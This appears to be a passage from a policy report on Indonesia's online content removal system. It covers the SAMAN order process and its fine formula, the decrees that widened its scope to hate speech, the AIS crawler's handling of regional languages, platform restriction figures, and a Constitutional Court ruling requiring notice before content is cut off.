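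The regulation gave TikTok little room to refuse by citing its internal policy. TikTok could have argued that the demand went beyond what supervision required, but after first refusing, it sent data in a letter dated the day of the suspension. No court appears to have considered whether the demand was too broad. Indonesia had also enforced its registration requirement in 2022, when it blocked PayPal, Steam and Yahoo, according to *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522* (Malichatoen, 2025), a policy paper for the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI).

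### How SAMAN sends removal orders

The ministry sends removal orders through SAMAN, an online system whose name abbreviates the Indonesian for "content moderation compliance system". It launched in February 2025 under Ministerial Decree 522 of 2024. The think-tank authors Nidhal, Athalla and Alfarisi (2025), in *Bayang-Bayang Penyensoran*, describe the process:

1. A government agency or law enforcement body reports a post to Komdigi, which verifies it and enters it into SAMAN.
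2. The platform receives an order to remove the post, within four hours if the ministry calls it urgent and within 24 hours otherwise.
3. If the platform does not comply, it gets a first warning letter without a fine, then a second and a third with fines that accumulate. The ministry can eventually block the service.

The size of a fine depends on a points formula in the decree:

Points = M × C × U × B × W × P × V

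M is the maximum number of points. The other letters are indices for content (C), user-generated content (U), business scale (B), warnings (W), compliance (P) and virality (V).

Because the formula multiplies the indices, a widely seen post costs a platform more than an equally unlawful post that few people saw. That is reasonable for a call to burn a building, but Malichatoen points out that it also makes popular investigative journalism expensive to defend. The virality index counts views or downloads at the time of the removal request, so a platform can't lower it by removing the post quickly.

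X paid about 80 million rupiah ($4,800) in Indonesia's first fine on a social media company, according to Kuniawan's *X pays fine in Indonesia’s first financial penalty over content moderation* (2025). The ministry had first imposed a fine with its second warning on 20 September 2025 and sent a third warning on 8 October, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines*. A company of X's size could ignore such a small fine for years, but losing access to Indonesian users would hurt it far more.

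A platform can object only after it has removed the post and paid any fine, or after the third warning. Komdigi, which issued the order, then has ten working days to rule on the objection. A lawful post could therefore come down in four hours and stay down for two weeks. Nidhal and colleagues also found that SAMAN had not replaced other channels. The national police's cybercrime directorate could still write to platforms directly, and some regional forces had done so before holidays and elections.

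### From gambling to hate speech

Decree 522 limited SAMAN's one-year pilot to pornography, gambling, terrorism, illegal financial services, and illegal food, drugs and cosmetics. Officials can recognise most of these without judging anyone's opinion. After the pilot, the system was to cover all content prohibited by Indonesian law, including hostility based on ethnicity, religion, race or social group. Indonesians call this category *SARA*, which is close to what Indians mean by "communal".

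On 13 March 2026 Komdigi issued Decree 127, which requires platforms to respond to removal orders within four hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's digital tightrope between safety and free speech* (2026). The decree covers disinformation and hate speech. Seasia's *Indonesia sets 4 hour deadline for platforms to remove hate speech, disinformation* reported that Komdigi justified it by citing the danger of panic, polarisation, loss of trust in state institutions, and conflict between ethnic, religious and racial groups. Nany Afrida, who chairs AJI, objected that phrases such as "content that disturbs society" could be stretched to cover investigative reporting.

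Loss of trust in state institutions doesn't belong with the other dangers, such as people being killed over a false story about a burnt mosque, because a true story about corruption also reduces that trust.

The ministry and the courts have both acted against speech about communal matters. During the riots of May 1998, mobs attacked Indonesians of Chinese descent, and many women were raped. In June 2025 the account @neohistoria_id posted a thread about officials who had denied the rapes, and @perupadata posted that data showed 152 victims of sexual violence, 20 of whom had died. According to Malichatoen, X told both accounts that Komdigi had reported their posts as allegedly unlawful. Neither post urged hostility to anyone. In 2020 a court convicted the journalist Diananta Putera Sumedi over a report on a land conflict in South Kalimantan, after accusations that he had spread SARA content.

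### The AIS crawler and regional languages

SAMAN starts with a report, so a person or program has to find the post first. One tool the ministry uses for this is AIS, a crawler it introduced in 2018, chiefly to find pornography and gambling. Crawlers collect web pages in bulk, as the bots in Nagpur's tool do, and can work from a list of keywords alone. It is uncertain how much AIS depends on AI. The SAMAN process that Nidhal and colleagues describe doesn't need AI, because agencies make the reports and the ministry verifies them.

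It is also unclear how well AIS handles Indonesia's several hundred regional languages. Javanese alone has tens of millions of speakers. It uses different vocabularies for familiar and respectful speech, so a keyword list drawn from one would miss the same threat in the other. Many people also mix Javanese or Sundanese with Indonesian in a single sentence. SEAHateCheck's functional tests cover Indonesian but not Javanese or Sundanese, so good scores on them are weak evidence of performance in those two languages.

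Language affects removals even if a person finds the post. Under Decree 127, a platform that receives an order about a sarcastic Sundanese post has four hours to find a reviewer who reads Sundanese. Removing the post unread takes less work and carries no fine.

### What lies behind Meta's 20.6 million restrictions

Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the first half of 2026, compared with the 5.44 million in India that Zahra reported. Indonesia has about a fifth of India's population, so its rate per person was roughly 19 times as high. Spending one minute on each of the roughly 114,000 items restricted per day would have required nearly 240 ministry staff working eight-hour shifts, so software must have selected most of the items.

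Gambling is the most likely explanation for totals on this scale. *Govt joins forces with Meta in ramped-up crackdown on bot-driven gambling spam* (Juwita, 2026) reports that Komdigi and Meta agreed in mid-2026 to form a joint team against a sharp rise in spam comments promoting gambling. Bots can post the same advert thousands of times, which would produce such totals far more easily than political posts could. The ministry had also focused on gambling since SAMAN's pilot.

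The evidence for this is indirect, however. Antara's *Indonesia, Meta launch team to combat online gambling spam* (2026) appeared on 4 July, after the half-year had ended, so the team's work can't explain the figure. Spam that Meta deletes under its own rules also would not normally count as a restriction under local law. It is therefore uncertain how much of the total concerned gambling and how much concerned hate speech or politics. Even if only 1% were political posts, that would be 206,000 items.

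The total covers a period that began months after the 2025 unrest ended, so it doesn't measure the response to that unrest. Another protest took place on 27 August 2026, after that period. Infobanknews reported that Komdigi tightened its monitoring that day to look for disinformation, slander, hate speech and provocation.

### The 127 posts that outsiders could check

The Indonesian digital rights organisation SAFEnet and media monitor Remotivi have collected cases from people who reported that a post had been removed or restricted. By 8 November 2026 they had 127 cases and attributed 94 (74%) to requests from Komdigi, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). Thirty-two cases involved criticism of the president, another 32 involved criticism of officials and the government, and 13 concerned forest and land fires.

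The examples are hard to reconcile with a system meant to target gambling and terrorism content. X told users that Komdigi had reported two posts criticising the president's slow response to the fires as allegedly unlawful. It sent a similar notice about a post mourning animals caught in a fire at Way Kambas. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, the most common measure was hiding posts from users in Indonesia (25 of 43 items).

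In September the groups had counted 73 cases, 66 of them from the ministry, Komdigi. Their count rose by 54 over the next two months, with 28 of the new cases from Komdigi and 26 from platforms applying their own rules. Platforms accounted for almost half of the new cases, up from less than a tenth of the earlier ones. They may have become more cautious, or they may be citing their own rules for removals Komdigi requested, since they don't always disclose such requests.

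A senior official replied on 13 November that the ministry could not identify the 94 cases and that its own count might be higher or lower. He accepted that mistakes were possible and offered to open the records for comparison. He also said the system connecting the ministry with platforms keeps records that nobody can alter and auditors can check. His offer is better than any an Indian police force has made about its notices. Like SFLC.in's examples from Delhi, the 127 cases can't show how common political removals are, but a random sample of the ministry's records could.

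SAFEnet also reported that people who called on the government to act over the fires had received threats from strangers who knew their real names and workplaces and told them to delete posts by a deadline. The groups did not identify the senders, and there is no evidence that the names came from platforms or the ministry. A leak of account data could expose government critics to similar threats.

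### The Constitutional Court and the right to notice

The ministry's power to cut off content comes from Article 40(2b) of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to that power. According to a summary published by the DPR, Indonesia's parliament, the petitioners had argued that the power was arbitrary because officials did not have to issue a written decision and the people affected had no way to complain or recover what they had lost. AJI complained in Liputan6's *AJI disappointed with court ruling backing government's authority to block internet* (2021) that the judges had treated the internet only as a threat.

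On 29 September 2026 the court partly reversed its position, ruling that the government must send a digital or written notice with reasons before it cuts off access to content, according to Wisesa (2026), in *MK*. The judges said notice would help the people affected learn the basis for the action and challenge it. India's Supreme Court has yet to decide whether authors have such a right.

Notifying authors of a removal lets them challenge it in court afterward without requiring a judge to approve it first. It need not delay urgent removals, because a digital notice takes seconds to send. By mid-November Komdigi was preparing a public notice system but had announced no launch date. SAFEnet's director also wanted the ministry to state the legal basis of every request and give users an effective appeal. The ministry could state the legal basis with little extra work, since staff already verify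 and document each post before they order its removal.
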